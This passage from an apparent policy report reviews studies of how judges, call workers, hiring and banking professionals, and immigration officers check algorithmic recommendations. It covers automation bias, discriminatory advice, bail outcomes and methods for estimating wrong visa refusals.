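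A strict judge can achieve a low misconduct rate just by detaining more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 144 of them (18%) miss court or get arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 800 with the lowest risk scores. If 125 of those (15.6%) would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm's.

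Judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from how defendants behaved when their judge released nearly everyone with a low score.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

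The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, which confirms that the override rate is a poor measure of review quality. They had similar experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

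The study is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced official improves on a tool. Its estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so it does not show that courts should let only those judges override the tool. Judges in this city also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings typically lasted less than five minutes, so the judges had little chance to learn anything the report left out.

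Officials' discretion can be more valuable in other work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. When an algorithm rather than managers assigned cases to analysts, the share completed on time fell by five percentage points. However, the experiment tested who should assign work, not whether anyone could spot a wrong recommendation.

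### Advice that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed arithmetic task and played a game that measured whether they would repay money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

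About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those using the discriminatory model favoured men and disadvantaged Italians, whereas those without AI favoured women. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences.

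Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. The discriminatory model still changed who got the job or the loan, though an auditor who saw so many overrides might conclude that the reviewers were judging independently. A model that flags visa applicants by nationality could likewise change who gets a visa, even if officers often reject its flags.

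The experiment is a less direct test of whether people can spot factual mistakes. The discriminatory model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%), so the professionals had a financial reason to follow it.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) examined a similar problem in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whatever the prediction's source.

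The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. This work found no automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier cite it as demonstrating such bias in public administration. The result doesn't prove that officials check advice well, since people can defer too much to software and experts alike.

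### Why the results differ

| Study | Reviewers | Basis for calling advice wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare call workers | The tool should have shown another score | They caught many scores that were too low, but fewer that were too high |
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail judges | Missed court dates and new arrests | 90% did worse than the algorithm |
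| Gaudeul and colleagues | Human resources and banking staff | The model favoured men and Germans | They followed it as often as a fair model |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Members of the public and civil servants | Other evidence contradicted the prediction | They did not defer to software more than to experts |

Access to other information probably explains much of the difference. Allegheny's call workers heard the phone call and could look up the family's records, which the software fault had not altered. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both conditions helped, though they could not test either separately. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw six facts about each applicant, all of which the discriminatory model had used.

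Some errors are also easier to see than others. A call worker who knows that a family has a long history with the authorities has good reason to doubt a score of 3, but a judge cannot check whether a defendant will come to court next month. Reviewers of airline passenger data, who rejected most hits, could probably settle many of them by checking an identity. Reviewing a prediction that someone will overstay is closer to the judge's task.

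Expertise matters less than expected. Years of experience did not distinguish the better judges from the worse ones, and the human resources staff also had relevant experience, since they made hiring decisions for a living. People learn from experience to recognise mistakes only if they find out when they were wrong, and participants in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained that they received no such feedback.

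### Attempts to improve review

Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. In an immigration office, the officer would record a view of the application before seeing whether the software had flagged it. This takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. Some later proposed concentrating on unusual answers, or on students whom the AI had given too few points to pass. An immigration office could have officers make their own decisions first on a random sample of applications and on those where a flag would make the most difference.

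Explaining how a tool reached its result has often failed to help reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. The Joint Research Centre's participants also saw how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade. Giving officials the original evidence, as in Allegheny, looks more promising than explaining the score.

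According to Green, training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it. Effects can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier practice.

**Planted errors.** *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment comparing how people report illegal online content without AI, with correct AI advice and with deliberately wrong advice. The wrong advice names a legal category that is closely related to the correct one, too broad or irrelevant. An immigration office could vary its test errors in the same way, from a slightly wrong visa condition to a criminal record that belongs to someone else. If officials caught only the obvious errors, an overall detection rate would hide their failure to catch subtle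 ones. Such experiments measure how well people review advice, which is a separate question from whether regular tests keep officials alert.

**Reasons and accountability.** IPIC and ICE's detention tool require a written explanation only from officials who disagree with the recommendation. Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that still need evaluation. In Allegheny, call workers declined to investigate a third of the cases that needed a supervisor's approval to close. This shows that such requirements do not stop people from overriding, but not how many more cases they would have closed without the requirement.

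Participants in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raised a concern about Avola, a tool that makes recommendations to caseworkers. One suggested that caseworkers might hesitate to disagree with its recommendations because they are short of time and have to justify each disagreement to quality-assurance staff. This is plausible, but the participant was not reporting a measured effect.

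Requiring reviewers to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing would remove the incentive to agree, but none of the experiments above tested this rule. Related evidence is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when others could see how much they used it. The researchers had to overrule 14% of the recommendations a comparison group had accepted to bring its reliance down to the same level. But relying less on advice helps only if the advice people reject is wrong.

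Public scrutiny can also lead officials to defer to a tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits afterwards. Voters may blame a judge for a crime committed by someone the judge released, but they seldom hear about a harmless person in jail. Having officials explain why they agreed with a recommendation would therefore work best if auditors examined refusals and detentions as closely as approvals and releases.

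### What carries over to immigration

Few studies have tested immigration officials directly. The Dutch foreign ministry's experiment varied the label on invented visa applicants. Because those applicants had no correct outcome, the experiment could measure whether the label influenced decisions but not whether the decisions were wrong. Hausman's study of ICE showed that removing release recommendations halved releases, but it did not show which releases had been right.

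Immigration officers often lack the conditions that seem to have helped in Allegheny, where call workers had time to inspect the original records. Visa officers may face both time pressure and complex tasks, which earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues links to overreliance on software.

In the follow-up interviews, the Joint Research Centre's participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An immigration officer whose managers care most about preventing overstays may do the same, even after noticing that a flag is unfair. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A likely reason, according to Albright, is that judges who follow the tool bear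 less of the blame for a mistake. This supports the similar explanation for the fall in ICE's releases.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) adds that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, which limits what even an excellent officer can do under approval-only automation.

Wrong refusals are harder to discover than wrong approvals, but the method used to study bail judges could help count them. A visa office could assign low-risk applications to officers at random and use border records to see who overstayed.

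| Officer | Applications | Approved | Overstayed, as a share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 800 | 2.0% |
| B | 1,000 | 900 | 2.5% |
| C | 1,000 | 980 | 2.9% |

The overstay rate rises by 0.5 percentage points for every 100 extra approvals, so if an officer approved everyone, about 3% would overstay, or about 30 of every 1,000 applicants. Officer A approved 16 of them and so refused about 14. The other 186 people Officer A refused would probably have gone home on time.

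This estimate would show the office how many harmless travellers its officers turn away, and whether officers who see a risk flag turn away more. It would not identify the 186, and some of them may have failed another visa condition. Canada's immigration department assigns files partly by expertise, so it would have to assign a sample of files to officers at random before making the estimate.
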